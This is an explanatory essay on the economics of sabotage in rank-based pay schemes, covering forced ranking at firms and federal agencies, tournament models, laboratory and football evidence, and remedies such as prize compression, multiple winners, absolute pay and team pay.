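# Incentive designs that curb sabotage in competitive evaluation

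## Why does paying by rank invite sabotage?

A *contest* is a situation in which several parties spend time, money or effort that they cannot get back, in the hope of a prize that not all of them can win. Examples include elections, lawsuits, patent races, sports and promotions. A contestant may be a person, a firm or an AI agent whose score depends on how other agents do, and the organizer is whoever sets the rules and the rewards. A contestant can get ahead by doing better work or by making a rival's work worse. In the 1890s John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen solely to follow competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) collect this and many other cases in *Sabotage in Contests*, their survey of the economics literature, including male bowerbirds that wreck one another's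 decorated nests to win mates. Economists began to model such behavior in the 1980s and have since proposed and tested a range of remedies.

Here, *effort* means action that raises a contestant's own output, and *sabotage* means action that lowers a rival's output, or the organizer's measurement of it, in order to win. Both burden the contestant, whether through time spent, the trouble of hiding the act or the risk of a penalty. Sabotage includes quiet acts, such as an engineer keeping a useful finding from a colleague in order to outrank them, or a reviewer marking down a competitor's good work.

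Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage from similar behavior. A sprinter who takes a banned drug is cheating, but the drug raises the sprinter's own output without affecting the rivals' output. (Cheating and sabotage can overlap, as when Sonny Liston allegedly boxed Muhammad Ali with an irritant on his gloves.) A worker who reports a colleague for padding expenses, with nothing to gain by it, is punishing a norm violation. People who destroy other players' winnings in a "money-burning" experiment, for no material return, are acting out of spite. A saboteur is motivated by the prize and need not feel any ill will, so an organizer who changes the prize, or how it is won, can hope to change the behavior.

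### Why organizers rank at all

The standard case for paying by rank comes from *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981). In a *rank-order tournament*, the organizer fixes the prizes in advance and awards them by position, regardless of the margin of victory. Lazear and Rosen compared this scheme with a piece rate, which pays a worker a fixed amount per unit of output. They proved that for workers who care only about their average earnings, the best version of each scheme produces the same effort. The choice between them then depends on practical matters.

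Firms pay by rank partly because relative performance can be easier to measure than absolute performance. A manager can often tell which of two people did better without knowing what either was worth to the firm. Lazear and Rosen observed that salespeople, whose output is easy to count, typically earn piece rates, while executives compete for promotion. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not. The raise makes sense as a prize that mainly motivates the people still competing for it.

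Paying by rank can also protect workers from luck that affects everyone, such as a supervisor who marks the whole team harshly or a bad year for the firm. A common shock like this changes every contestant's output but not their order, so workers who dislike risk may prefer being paid by rank over pay that depends on how well the firm does.

The 1981 model does not include sabotage. It assumes that contestants commit themselves before they know who their opponent will be, which nearly rules sabotage out, but people who share an office usually know whom they are competing against.

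### Forced ranking at Microsoft and after

Forced ranking, or "stack ranking", turns the annual review into a tournament. Managers must sort fixed shares of their staff into grades, and raises, bonuses and sometimes jobs depend on those grades. Olson (2013), in *Microsoft, GE, and the futility of ranking employees*, gives the typical shares as about 10% at the bottom, 50 to 60% in the middle and the rest at the top. Jack Welch made the system famous at General Electric, and Microsoft, Ford and Conoco copied it.

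A former Microsoft developer told the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, in an interview excerpted in Pixel Envy's *Stack Ranking*, that on a team of ten, two people would get a great review, seven a mediocre one and one a terrible one, no matter how good all ten were. Chowdhury and Gürtler quote a Microsoft engineer who said that colleagues would "openly sabotage other people's efforts", though much of the sabotage took the subtler form of withholding information. These accounts come from people who worked under the system and mostly hated it, and they include no count of incidents. The system's origin is also uncertain. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit it to Steve Ballmer, chief executive from 2000, but the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer describes it as unpopular for close to two decades, which would make it older than Ballmer's tenure.

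Microsoft gave up forced ranking in November 2013. Lisa Brummel, the head of human resources, announced "No more curve" and "No more ratings" in a memo published by GeekWire, a technology news site. Reviews would now also weigh what employees contributed to the success of others, which comes close to rewarding the opposite of sabotage. Other firms had already dropped the practice. Olson cites a 2011 survey in which the share of companies that reported using forced ranking had fallen from 42% to 14%.

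The practice has partly returned. *Stack Ranking* (Ekdahl, 2025) names Meta and Amazon among the companies shifting to methods of this kind. *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Meta expects to place about 20% of staff in its top category, 70% in the next, 7% below that and 3% at the bottom. The multipliers on the base bonus are 200% for the top category, 115% for the second, at most 50% for the third and zero for the last. Meta's internal memo presents the shares of staff in each category as a prediction, and the scheme amounts to a tournament only if managers must keep to them. According to the same article, Amazon now asks staff to list three to five accomplishments in their reviews, which does not in itself rank them.

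The United States government has gone further. In September 2025 its human resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), allowed agencies to fix the share of senior executives in each rating category. *Federal HR Office Moves to Curb High Scores for Senior Staff* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that 96% of those executives received top ratings in 2023. OPM's director extended the change to most other staff the following summer. *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (Kupor, 2026) announced that the ban on forced distributions would end on August 6, 2026, and that OPM would gain the power to impose a standard distribution across agencies.

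A cap of 40% on high ratings followed in September. Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026) reports that OPM called it "a ceiling, not a target" and said fewer top performers should mean bigger bonuses for each. The cap covers the top two ratings together, and OPM has also made large bonuses easier to award, according to Newhouse's *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds* (2026). In 2024, the highest rating alone went to 43% of employees below the senior level, according to FedManager's *OPM Says New Performance Rating Rules Apply to Current Evaluation Cycle*. So unless ratings fall a long way, the cap will bind, and one employee's high rating will come at the expense of another's. The main federal employees' union objects that staff will in effect compete against one another, and Heckman's *A rushed and complicated system* (2026)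 reports a risk of pitting teammates against each other. These are forecasts, but they are what the theory would predict.

### When sabotage pays

Chowdhury and Gürtler set out a general model that covers nearly all the cases above. A contestant who cares only about average earnings expects to receive

expected payoff = w + p(e, s) × Δ − c(e, s)

Here w is the loser's prize, which the contestant gets win or lose, and the prize gap Δ is the winner's prize minus the loser's. The chance of winning, p, depends on everybody's effort e and sabotage s, while the cost c depends only on the contestant's own effort and sabotage.

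Now let the contestant do slightly more sabotage against one rival. The chance of winning rises by ∂p/∂s, the change in p per unit of sabotage, and each point of that chance is worth a point of Δ. The cost rises by ∂c/∂s. As long as the gain is larger than the cost, it pays to go on. But costs mount, since the easy acts come first and the danger of discovery grows, and so the contestant stops where

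(∂p/∂s) × Δ = ∂c/∂s

Suppose the prizes are $10,000 and $4,000, so Δ is $6,000, and each hour spent obstructing a colleague raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. Each hour is then worth $60 to the contestant. If the first hour costs $40 in lost time and risk, the second $55 and the third $70, the contestant will obstruct for two hours and stop. If even the first hour cost more than $60, there would be no sabotage. The loser's prize w does not appear in the condition, so raising both prizes by the same amount leaves the incentive unchanged.

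Effort follows the same rule, with e in place of s, so a bigger gap encourages both effort and sabotage. In Lazear and Rosen's version, two equally able contestants each produce effort plus luck, and the larger total wins. When neither can gain by changing their effort, the marginal cost of effort equals g(0) × Δ. Here g(0) is the probability density of a tie in luck, which roughly measures how often the contestants' luck is close enough for a little extra effort to decide the winner. If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), so in a noisier contest the organizer needs a bigger gap to get the same effort.

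Lazear added sabotage to this framework in 1989. In the simplest case, each contestant can reduce the other's output as well as raise their own. Reducing a rival's output by one unit changes the lead by as much as producing one more unit, so the marginal gain from sabotage is also g(0) × Δ. An organizer who widens the prize gap to encourage effort therefore raises the reward for sabotage at the same rate, and how contestants respond depends on which action is easier. A piece rate avoids this problem because a worker's pay per unit doesn't depend on a colleague's output.

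The remedies can also be grouped by which term of the condition they mainly affect. Prize compression, which Lazear recommended, reduces Δ. Absolute pay, which depends only on a contestant's own measured output, and team pay, which rises with the group's joint output, go further and remove the prize for outranking a colleague. Δ also drives effort, so any of these remedies may weaken the incentive to work.

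Other remedies leave the prizes alone and reduce ∂p/∂s, the effect of sabotage on a contestant's chance of winning. Contestants cannot target their sabotage if they do not know who their rivals are or which of them is ahead. Considering outside candidates also helps, because harming a colleague does nothing to an outsider who may still get the job. Where contestants score one another's work, giving a low mark is about the easiest way to sabotage a rival. The organizer can keep contestants from gaining this way by appointing judges who do not compete, or by adopting an *impartial rule*, under which no contestant's report can change their own chance of winning.

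That leaves ∂c/∂s, the cost of the act. Penalties raise it, and so do exposure and the prospect that the victim will hit back.

### What sabotage destroys

Sabotage most obviously wastes the time and money contestants spend on it. Two equal contestants sabotage each other to the same extent, so their efforts cancel out and each still wins half the time. Both would be better off if neither could sabotage. Victims may also spend resources on defense, which produces nothing either. Sabotage also damages the contestants' output, a loss to the organizer, who wanted the work.

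Discouraged effort is harder to see. It arises when sabotage takes a share of whatever the victim produces, or makes the victim's work harder, so that extra effort yields less. It does not arise in the simplest model, where sabotage takes a fixed amount off a contestant's total and leaves the reward for one more unit of effort unchanged. Contestants may also try less hard when doing well draws attacks. Gürtler and Münster showed in 2010 that in a contest of several rounds, contestants may hold back early to avoid becoming the leader whom everyone else then sabotages. In a later model, the same two economists assumed that people also suffer psychologically from being a target, and found that it can be rational to help one's rivals in the early rounds, or even to sabotage oneself.

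Sabotage, or the fear of it, can benefit society. Some effort is socially wasteful, such as lobbying that only decides who gets a license, so society gains if the fear of sabotage discourages it. A candidate who exposes an opponent's lies is also a saboteur under the definition above, but the exposure helps voters.

### Why the strongest contestant draws fire

When a contest has three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose a target, and paying by rank makes the strongest rival the best choice. To win, a contestant must beat every rival, including whichever one does best. Suppose Ana will produce about 100 units, Ben 80 and Carla 75, and luck can move each total by a few units. Carla gains nothing by sabotaging Ben, because Ana would still be ahead. Only sabotage against Ana can change Carla's chance of winning, and the same is true for Ben, so both have reason to target Ana. Chowdhury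 and Gürtler trace the idea to a 1954 analysis of three-way duels, in which the most accurate shooter may not be the most likely to survive, because the other two have every reason to fire at that shooter first.

Chen (2003) and Münster (2007) both found that the ablest contestant in a tournament suffers the most sabotage, and that able people may therefore stay out, according to Amegashie's *Sabotage in Contests* (2013). The organizer is then left with mediocre contestants. This could easily be the most harmful consequence where a contest's value lies in its best entry, as in a patent race. It is also the least visible, because the people who stayed away leave no trace in the results. Amegashie suggests politics as an example, since campaigns that rely on insults may deter people with better alternatives.

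The rule has exceptions that depend on the contest's structure. If contestants can first eliminate some of their rivals, they may gain by attacking the weak ones early. Amegashie and Runkel found that in a knockout with two semifinals, the most able contestant may be the one who interferes, by helping the weaker side in the other semifinal to get an easier final. Gürtler found that in a contest between teams, the best target may be the opposing team's weakest member. When members' contributions complement one another and extra work brings diminishing returns, a given amount of damage hurts the team most if it falls on that member.

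At the judo world championships, less able fighters more often broke up attacks by unsporting means, mostly against abler opponents. This seems to fit the main prediction, but a judo bout has only two contestants, so it cannot test an argument about choosing among rivals. A more likely explanation is that weaker fighters gain less from honest effort, so they turn to sabotage.

### Why field evidence is scarce

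Much of the evidence comes from judo because referees record fouls, while firms seldom record sabotage, which is usually hidden and often illegal. There are many anecdotes about sabotage in offices. One passed from the magazine columnist John Dvorak through two academic articles before Amegashie repeated it. In it, a friend of Dvorak's won promotion by breaking into the office messaging system, reading everyone's memos, damaging the group's shared software and rearranging colleagues' appointments. The story may well be true, but it doesn't show how common such sabotage is.

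In a 1998 study, Drago and Garvey surveyed Australian employees about helping coworkers, which people admit to more readily than harming them. Workers were less willing to help one another when they had more to gain from promotion. However, withholding help is a mild form of the sabotage the theory describes, and a survey cannot rule out other differences between workplaces with large promotion prizes and those without.

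Most of the remaining evidence comes from experiments. *The hidden cost of firing your lowest performers* (Miller, 2026) describes a recent two-part experiment, which found that firing by rank can raise productivity for a while but leaves the remaining employees less trusting, less cooperative and more willing to undercut one another. Experimenters can count every act of sabotage and change one rule at a time, which no firm will let them do. However, their participants often encounter sabotage as a permitted choice on a screen, for small stakes and against people they will never see again.

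## Does a smaller gap between winners and losers reduce sabotage?

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, found that where pay depends on comparisons between colleagues, some narrowing of the pay gap between winners and losers is efficient because it discourages sabotage. This is a sounder reason for narrow pay scales than the one personnel managers often give, which is that they keep the peace among staff. Lazear thought that claim far from obvious, because a narrow scale may disappoint the best workers. The sabotage argument applies within the group that the firm compares, such as two clerks who want the same supervisor's job. It gives no reason to bring a clerk's salary closer to the chief executive's.

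In the earlier example, halving the $6,000 gap would cut the value of an hour of obstruction from $60 to $30. Even the first hour costs $40, so the sabotage would end. But an hour of honest work would also lose half its value, so how far to narrow the gap depends on how much effort the organizer loses for each unit of sabotage prevented. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a more drastic proposal by Drago and Turnbull (1991), which is to replace tournaments with other incentives where sabotage is a serious threat.

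### A model with three contestants

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, built a model simple enough to work through by hand. An organizer sets the prizes for three contestants. The one with the highest output takes the winner's prize, and the other two each get the loser's prize. Effort e costs a contestant e²/70, and sabotage s costs s²/20. Sabotage is the more expensive of the two, unit for unit, because a saboteur also has to hide the act. Each unit of it takes one unit off the output of both rivals, so that

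output = own effort + luck − the two rivals' sabotage

Luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −60 and +60, a range of 120. When all three contestants behave alike, one more unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by 1/120. One more unit of sabotage does the same, since it moves both rivals back by a unit instead of moving the saboteur forward. Either is therefore worth Δ/120. The next unit of effort costs 2e/70 and the next unit of sabotage 2s/20, and setting each cost equal to Δ/120 gives

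e = 7Δ/24 and s = Δ/12

Every contestant has two saboteurs to contend with, so the average output per contestant is

7Δ/24 − 2 × Δ/12 = Δ/8

With a gap of 96, for example, each contestant puts in 28 units of effort and 8 of sabotage and ends up with 12 units of output. Sabotage destroys four-sevenths of what contestants produce, whatever the gap. Output still rises as the gap Δ widens, so an organizer who cares only about output should make the gap as wide as possible.

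That conclusion depends on the price of sabotage. Suppose it costs s²/k instead, where a larger k means cheaper sabotage. Then s = kΔ/240, and output per contestant becomes

(70 − 2k)Δ/240

At k = 35, effort and sabotage cancel out, and the gap makes no difference to output. Above 35, widening the gap always lowers output, so the best gap is zero. If k is 50, for example, a gap of 96 still produces 28 units of effort from each contestant, but it also produces 20 units of sabotage, and average output is 12 units below zero.

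Compression can pay well before that point, because output is not the only thing that counts. The contestants bear the cost of their effort and their sabotage, and a firm that has to attract workers must compensate them for it. Suppose that a unit of output is worth one unit of money. If sabotage were impossible, the best gap would be 120, which would bring out 35 units of effort at a cost of 17.5. With sabotage at its original price (k = 20), the same gap yields only 15 units of output per contestant and costs each of them 22.5, so the contest destroys more than it creates. The gap that leaves the largest surplus is

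Δ = 120 × (70 − 2k)/(70 + k)

which comes to 40 when k is 20. This is Lazear's result in numbers. Any possibility of sabotage makes the best gap smaller, and it shrinks to nothing as k approaches 35.

The value of k depends on the people as well as the workplace. Lazear distinguished "hawks", who find sabotage easy, from "doves", who find it hard. A firm might want to offer hawks a narrow gap and doves a wide one, but Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that people have no incentive to choose the contest designed for their type.

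### What 336 students did

Harbring and Irlenbusch ran this contest with 336 students at laboratories in Bonn and Erfurt. Each anonymous group of one organizer and three contestants stayed together for 30 rounds. In every round the organizer either declined to offer a contract or chose total pay of 300 or 600 talers, the laboratory's currency, and one of five prize gaps: 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192. With the widest gap and the lower total, the winner received 228 talers and each loser 36. After seeing the offer, the contestants chose their effort and sabotage. The organizer earned three talers per unit of output and paid 30% of the contestants' wages. Participants earned an average of 19.40 euros for a session of about two hours.

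Effort and sabotage both rose with the gap, as Lazear had predicted, but less steeply than in the model. Each additional taler of gap raised effort by 0.110 units, against a prediction of 0.292, and sabotage by 0.041, against 0.083. Because each contestant had two saboteurs, sabotage offset most of the extra effort, and output rose by only 0.030 per taler, about a quarter of the predicted 0.125. If sabotage had risen by 0.055 per taler, output would not have risen at all.

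The table compares the model's predictions with what Harbring and Irlenbusch estimated for each gap, measured as the change from flat pay.

| Prize gap | Effort: predicted | Effort: observed | Sabotage: predicted | Sabotage: observed | Output: predicted | Output: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | +14 | +7.1 | +4 | +4.4 | +6 | −1.5 |
| 96 | +28 | +13.4 | +8 | +5.3 | +12 | +2.8 |
| 144 | +42 | +17.6 | +12 | +6.4 | +18 | +4.9 |
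| 192 | +56 | +20.9 | +16 | +8.2 | +24 | +4.7 |

Sabotage did not grow evenly as the gap widened. The smallest gap produced more than half as much sabotage as the largest, but only a third as much effort. A small gap may therefore be a poor compromise, since it gives people a reason to obstruct one another but little reason to work. The output figures are too imprecise to settle this. Only the gap of 144 produced output that was statistically significantly different from output under flat pay, and only by a lenient standard.

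Another weakness of the experiment is that Harbring and Irlenbusch let organizers choose the gap each round, after seeing how their group had behaved, instead of assigning it at random. An organizer whose group was prone to sabotage may have narrowed the gap in response, which would make wide gaps look less harmful than they are. In preliminary results from an earlier experiment, sabotage rose more than effort as the gap widened (Harbring and Irlenbusch 2004). Wider gaps do seem to increase sabotage, but it is less certain how much they increase it relative to effort, which determines whether narrowing the gap is worthwhile.

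### Generous pay, plain words and conversation

In theory, raising all three prizes equally should affect neither sabotage nor effort. This held for sabotage, but effort rose by about nine units when the organizer chose the higher prize total. Harbring and Irlenbusch interpret this as reciprocity, with contestants working harder in return for the organizer's generosity. Contestants could also have reciprocated by sabotaging less, but that would have hurt their own chances of winning, while working harder improved them. The effect persisted in the last round, when they could not hope for further generosity.

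An organizer could thus replace some of the effort lost when the gap is narrowed by paying everyone more. Widening the gap by about 80 talers raised effort by the same amount but also increased sabotage. However, the organizer's share of the extra pay was 90 talers a round, while the extra output was worth only about 72 talers to the organizer.

In the main version of the experiment, the instructions used neutral terms, and contestants chose "number A" and "number B". Another version cast them as employees who chose a level of "work" and a level of "sabotage". Average sabotage was lower in that version, at 7.1 units compared with 9.5. Most of the drop came under flat pay, where contestants had sabotaged one another even with no prize at stake. Sabotage there fell from 5.7 to 2.3. In tournaments it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be chance. Calling sabotage by its name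 therefore looks like a weak substitute for a smaller gap. The word "sabotage" may not explain the whole drop either, because the new instructions also changed the setting to a workplace.

Conversation had a much larger effect. In a third version, all four members of a group could send text messages to the whole group. Sabotage fell to 4.4 units, and average output more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7. Organizers offered flat pay instead of a tournament in 60% of cases, compared with 29% in the main version. Almost half of all contracts were flat pay at the higher total. In effect, the contestants promised to work hard and not sabotage one another if the organizer paid them well and equally. Flat pay with conversation produced 32.6 units of output, twice what tournaments produced without conversation.

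These agreements relied on the contestants having more rounds to play together, and in the last round the effect of conversation on effort and sabotage disappeared. The organizer could also read every message, which may be why the contestants never discussed the obvious alternative of all making little effort and taking turns to win. Harbring and Irlenbusch were more cautious in their 2011 version, also called *Sabotage in Tournaments*, where they wrote that conversation *can* curb sabotage when it leads to an agreement on flat prizes and higher output.

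### Do organizers narrow the gap themselves?

The organizers in these experiments, who were also students, seem to have understood the risk of sabotage. In a further version where sabotage was impossible, they chose a tournament in about 85% of cases, most often the one with the widest gap and the lower total pay. When sabotage was possible, they chose a tournament in only 59% of cases.

Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and David Huffman found a similar pattern in a 2008 experiment that Harbring and Irlenbusch summarize. Each of two contestants could either destroy all of the other's output or leave it alone. Contestants chose destruction less often when the gap was small, and organizers offered smaller gaps when destruction was an option.

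An organizer who narrows the gap as a precaution loses effort even if nobody would have sabotaged anyone, so the threat of sabotage may hurt a firm that has none to report. Corgnet and colleagues observed a related loss in a laboratory workplace where employees could manipulate how their work looked to the person rewarding it. (This counts as sabotage only if it makes a rival look worse.) Their working paper, *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, reports that performance suffered because organizers offered weaker incentives when employees could influence them. According to Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2019), equal pay deterred the manipulation and raised production. As with the token contest above, an organizer who weakens incentives without removing them may get less effort and still face sabotage.

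### Three points for a win

Football leagues provide a test outside the laboratory because they changed their prize gap on known dates. A draw gives each team one point and a defeat gives none. A win used to be worth two points. England raised this to three in 1981, and Spain and several other countries did so in 1995, hoping to encourage attacking play. The change increased what a leading team stood to lose if its opponent equalized from one point to two. An equalizer was still worth one point to the trailing team.

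Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared teams' behavior in the league with the same teams' behavior in a competition whose rewards had not changed. Under the new rule, teams attacked more but also did more to stop their opponents, and the number of goals stayed the same. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, teams fielded more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and committed more fouls. Teams that were ahead added defenders, scored less and allowed fewer shots. Attendance fell, and teams that did more to obstruct their opponents drew smaller crowds at away games, so the host clubs bore part of the loss.

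Fouls are a better measure of sabotage in football than defending, because the rules forbid fouls, while defending is a normal part of the game. Red cards, which send a player off for the rest of the match, are better still. Players have good reason to avoid them, since a team that loses a player is more likely to lose the match. *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage* (del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons, 2009) compared red cards in the Spanish first division in the last season under the old rule and the first under the new one.

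Red cards per match rose from 0.07 to 0.13 for teams that were ahead and from 0.12 to 0.16 for teams that were level, but fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for teams that were behind. The rise for leading teams and the fall for losing ones both remained after del Corral and colleagues controlled for the teams, the referee, local rivalries and the stage of the match. These two changes canceled out, so with the same controls the overall likelihood of a red card did not change. This pattern fits the incentives, since the leading team had more to protect. It also shows that a wider gap can shift sabotage from some contestants to others without increasing the total.

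Neither study is conclusive. Del Corral and colleagues had no comparison group, and the rise they found among leading teams rests on small counts, roughly 27 red cards in one season and 60 in the next. They chose adjacent seasons because a stricter rule on tackles from behind was also introduced in 1998/99, the later season in Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's study, and could have affected the number of fouls. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's comparison with another competition should correct for much of this effect, provided that the stricter rule applied there too.

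Del Corral and colleagues review studies from other countries, which also suggest that teams defended more after the change. In Portugal, favorites scored more, but underdogs defended more and scored less. In Germany, leading teams became more defensive, and both sides had fewer shots. In England, the average number of goals per match did not change. Most of this is ordinary defending, so it supports the claim that higher stakes encourage people to hold rivals back, but it is weaker evidence on whether they will break rules to do it.

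Lagziel, Lehrer and Raveh (2024), in *Resource Windfalls and Political Sabotage*, studied more than five million television advertisements from US elections for governor between 2010 and 2020. When a state's income from natural resources rises, its next governor can do more with the office, for the public or for private gain, so winning is worth more. Lagziel and colleagues found that higher stakes led to more campaign sabotage. But a windfall also strengthens the sitting governor, which could change how candidates campaign for reasons unrelated to the size of the prize.

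All of this field evidence comes from prizes that increased, so the case for narrowing the gap rests on the assumption that sabotage would fall if the gap shrank. The theory gives no reason to doubt this, but teams or colleagues that have learned to obstruct one another may not stop as soon as the organizer narrows the gap.

### Many winners and one loser

An organizer can also change how many contestants win. With a single winner, the strongest contestant draws the attacks, as when Ana was expected to produce 100 units, Ben 80 and Carla 75. If two of them win instead, nobody gains by attacking Ana, because Ben and Carla are competing with each other to avoid last place. They attack each other instead. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit this idea to a 2003 paper by Yumoto. Having more winners removes the reason for able people to stay out of the contest. In a contest of several rounds, it also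 gives everyone a reason to work hard early, because those who fall behind become the targets.

Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, asked what this does to an organizer who wants to find the ablest contestant, as in a promotion. Their three contestants compete for three prizes and can aim their sabotage at one rival or divide it between both. Call the difference between the first and second prizes D₁ and the difference between the second and third D₂. It pays to attack the stronger rival rather than the weaker one if

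D₁ × a > D₂ × b

Here a is how much more an attack on the stronger rival raises the attacker's chance of coming first than the same attack on the weaker rival would. Likewise, b is how much more an attack on the weaker rival raises the attacker's chance of avoiding last place than the same attack on the stronger rival would. Both are positive if luck follows a bell curve. D₂ is zero when there is a single winner, so the stronger rival is the better target, and D₁ is zero when there is a single loser, so the weaker rival is the better target.

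When only the winner gets a prize, sabotage can make the contest useless for finding the ablest contestant. As long as one rival is expected to do better than another, a contestant gains by shifting some sabotage from the weaker to the stronger, so the shifting stops only when everyone's expected output, after sabotage, is equal. In the case that Huang and colleagues solve in full, everyone puts half as much into sabotage as into effort. If three contestants' efforts are 50, 45 and 40, they commit 67.5 units of sabotage in total, with 27.5 against the strongest, 22.5 against the middle one and 17.5 against the weakest. Each is left with an output of 22.5, so the contest is no better than a random draw at picking the ablest. This requires contestants of fairly similar ability; if one is far enough behind, the others don't sabotage that one, and the outputs are no longer equal.

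If the organizer puts enough of the prize money into the difference between second and last place, each contestant attacks only the weaker of their two rivals. No one then attacks the strongest contestant, who is the most likely to come first. Huang and colleagues show that this holds only under certain conditions on the distribution of luck and the costs of effort and sabotage. Organizers will seldom know whether their own contest meets these conditions.

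Spreading the prizes in this way changes who is sabotaged more reliably than it changes the amount of sabotage. That suits a firm choosing its next manager, which mainly needs to see who is best. It is worse for a firm that depends on everyone's output, because the attacks now fall on its weakest members, who may already be struggling. The strongest may also put in less effort. Ana is 20 units ahead of Ben and 25 ahead of Carla, so if luck moves each total by only a few units, she can ease off considerably without risking last place.

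Many real schemes vary rewards at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. Under Meta's announced bonus multipliers, moving up from the second category to the top one adds 85% of the base bonus, while falling to the third costs at least 65%. If managers had to place a fixed share of employees in each category, an employee in the second could gain from harming colleagues ranked just above or just below.

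No experiment has yet tested whether sabotage shifts to different targets as Yumoto and Huang and colleagues predict. In the closest earlier experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the share of contestants who won and found that a balanced mix of winners and losers seemed to encourage effort. But each act of sabotage hit every rival at once, so contestants could not choose whom to target.

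## What happens when pay depends on team output or an absolute standard?

Even a narrow prize gap leaves some reward for harming a colleague. Drago and Turnbull's proposal to drop the tournament would remove it. The organizer can then pay people for their own output, for the group's output or for some mixture of the two. One formula covers all of these schemes for a pair of colleagues:

pay = a + b × own output − c × the other's output

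Suppose a worker's pay is a + b × (own output) − c × (colleague's output), where a is a fixed salary. Under relative performance pay, c is positive. If c is $8, a worker who destroys one unit of the colleague's output earns $8 more, so sabotage is worthwhile whenever it costs the worker less than that. Under absolute pay, such as a piece rate, c is zero, and destroying the colleague's output earns nothing. Under team pay, c is negative. If c is −$5, a worker loses $5 by destroying a unit of the colleague's output and gains $5 by helping the colleague produce one more.

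A tournament roughly fits the formula. Evenly matched contestants gain as much at the margin from damaging a rival's work as from their own effort, so for small changes a tournament works like a scheme in which b and c are equal. Narrowing the prize gap lowers b and c together. An organizer who can measure output in units rather than only rank it can keep b high and set c to zero.

### What absolute pay costs

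The main argument for keeping c above zero is luck. Suppose that each worker's output is the sum of effort, a common shock and individual luck. The variance of a worker's pay, which measures how widely it swings around its average, is then

(b − c)² × common variance + (b² + c²) × individual variance

Raising c cancels part of the common shock, because a bad year lowers the colleague's output too. But it also exposes the worker to the colleague's individual luck. The value of c that makes pay least risky balances the two effects:

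c = b × common variance / (common variance + individual variance)

Suppose two salespeople each earn $10 for every unit they sell, minus c for every unit the other sells. Their sales depend on a common shock with a variance of 36 (a standard deviation of 6 units) and individual luck with a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of 3). Pay varies least when c is $10 × 36/45, or $8, which reduces its standard deviation from about $67 under absolute pay to about $40. But each salesperson can now earn $8 by making the other lose a sale.

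The organizer can also choose a c between these extremes. If even the first unit of damage would cost a saboteur $3 in trouble and risk, a c of $3 causes no sabotage and still lowers the standard deviation to about $52, a little over half of the possible reduction. How much protection workers lose under absolute pay depends on the trade. If the two variances are swapped, so that most luck is individual, the least risky c is only $2, and it lowers the standard deviation by less than $2. Absolute pay then costs the organizer almost nothing extra. It is expensive where a recession or a bad harvest hits everyone at once, because workers who dislike risk will want higher pay for bearing it.

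Absolute pay also requires a standard that does not depend on comparing colleagues. Such standards can drift, as the near-universal top ratings of senior federal executives in the United States suggest. If the organizer responds by resetting everyone's target each year to the group's average, c rises above zero again, because a worker can then lower next year's target by holding colleagues back.

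Direct comparisons of absolute pay with tournaments are rare. Corgnet and colleagues cite one experiment, by Carpenter and others, in which people whose peers reported their output produced more under a piece rate than in a tournament. The newest field experiment, Dugar and Kamei's *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (2025), does not include absolute pay. Vegetable packers in West Bengal chose between two tournaments, and most chose the one with the smaller gap between prizes when colleagues scored their work. This suggests that workers will give up a chance of high pay for safety from sabotage, but not that they would prefer no ranking at all.

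### Free riding in teams

Team pay has a different drawback, which is that each worker has less incentive to produce as the group grows. Suppose the organizer pays $10 for each unit the group produces, divided equally. In a pair, each worker gets $5 for each unit that either of them produces, so b is $5 and c is −$5. In a group of ten, each gets $1 per unit. Bengt Holmström analyzed this problem in 1982. Each of n members bears the whole cost of their own effort but keeps only about 1/n of what it adds. If one more unit costs a worker $4 in effort, the worker will produce it in the pair but not in the group of ten, even though the ten together would receive $10 for it.

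Sharing dilutes the reward for help in the same way, so in a large firm a profit share may work much like flat pay, with no reason to sabotage others but little reason to help them. The organizer could pay each of the ten workers the full $10 per unit, but each unit would then cost $100 in wages. Sharing also doesn't remove the risk from the common shock. For the two salespeople, sharing equally lowers the standard deviation of pay only from $67 to $64, because it averages out individual luck but not a bad year that affects both.

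Free riding may be milder in practice than this arithmetic suggests. In the experiment on equal pay by Corgnet and colleagues, 224 students at an American university worked in groups of four, adding up tables of 36 numbers for two ten-minute periods. They could browse the web at any time. Some groups divided their earnings equally, so each member received a quarter of the money their own work earned for the group. In other groups, each member's pay depended on their own recorded output. When nobody could falsify the records, the groups that shared earnings equally produced slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance.

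In other groups, members could inflate their own record, but doing so froze their screen for 30 seconds. When a group divided its real earnings in proportion to recorded output, inflation took money from teammates. Members paid this way spent 13.8% of their time on inflation, compared with 2.0% under equal pay, and groups with equal pay now produced 28.7% more. Inflation didn't damage teammates' output, but a similar argument applies to sabotage that does. Beviá and Corchón showed in 2006 that when members divide their joint output according to contribution, a saboteur gains a larger share of a smaller total, and that people spend less time on sabotage when shares depend less on contribution.

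The experiment probably understates free riding over a working year. The sessions were short, and participants shirked little, spending only 2.5% of their time on the web across all groups. Evidence from firms covers longer periods. Deakin University's *Profit-sharing could help boost productivity, wage growth* describes a meta-analysis of 56 studies with 355 estimates. Professor Doucouliagos concludes from it that employees work harder when they have a financial stake in the company. Free riding evidently does not cancel the whole benefit of profit sharing, although firms that choose to share profits may differ from others in ways that also raise productivity.

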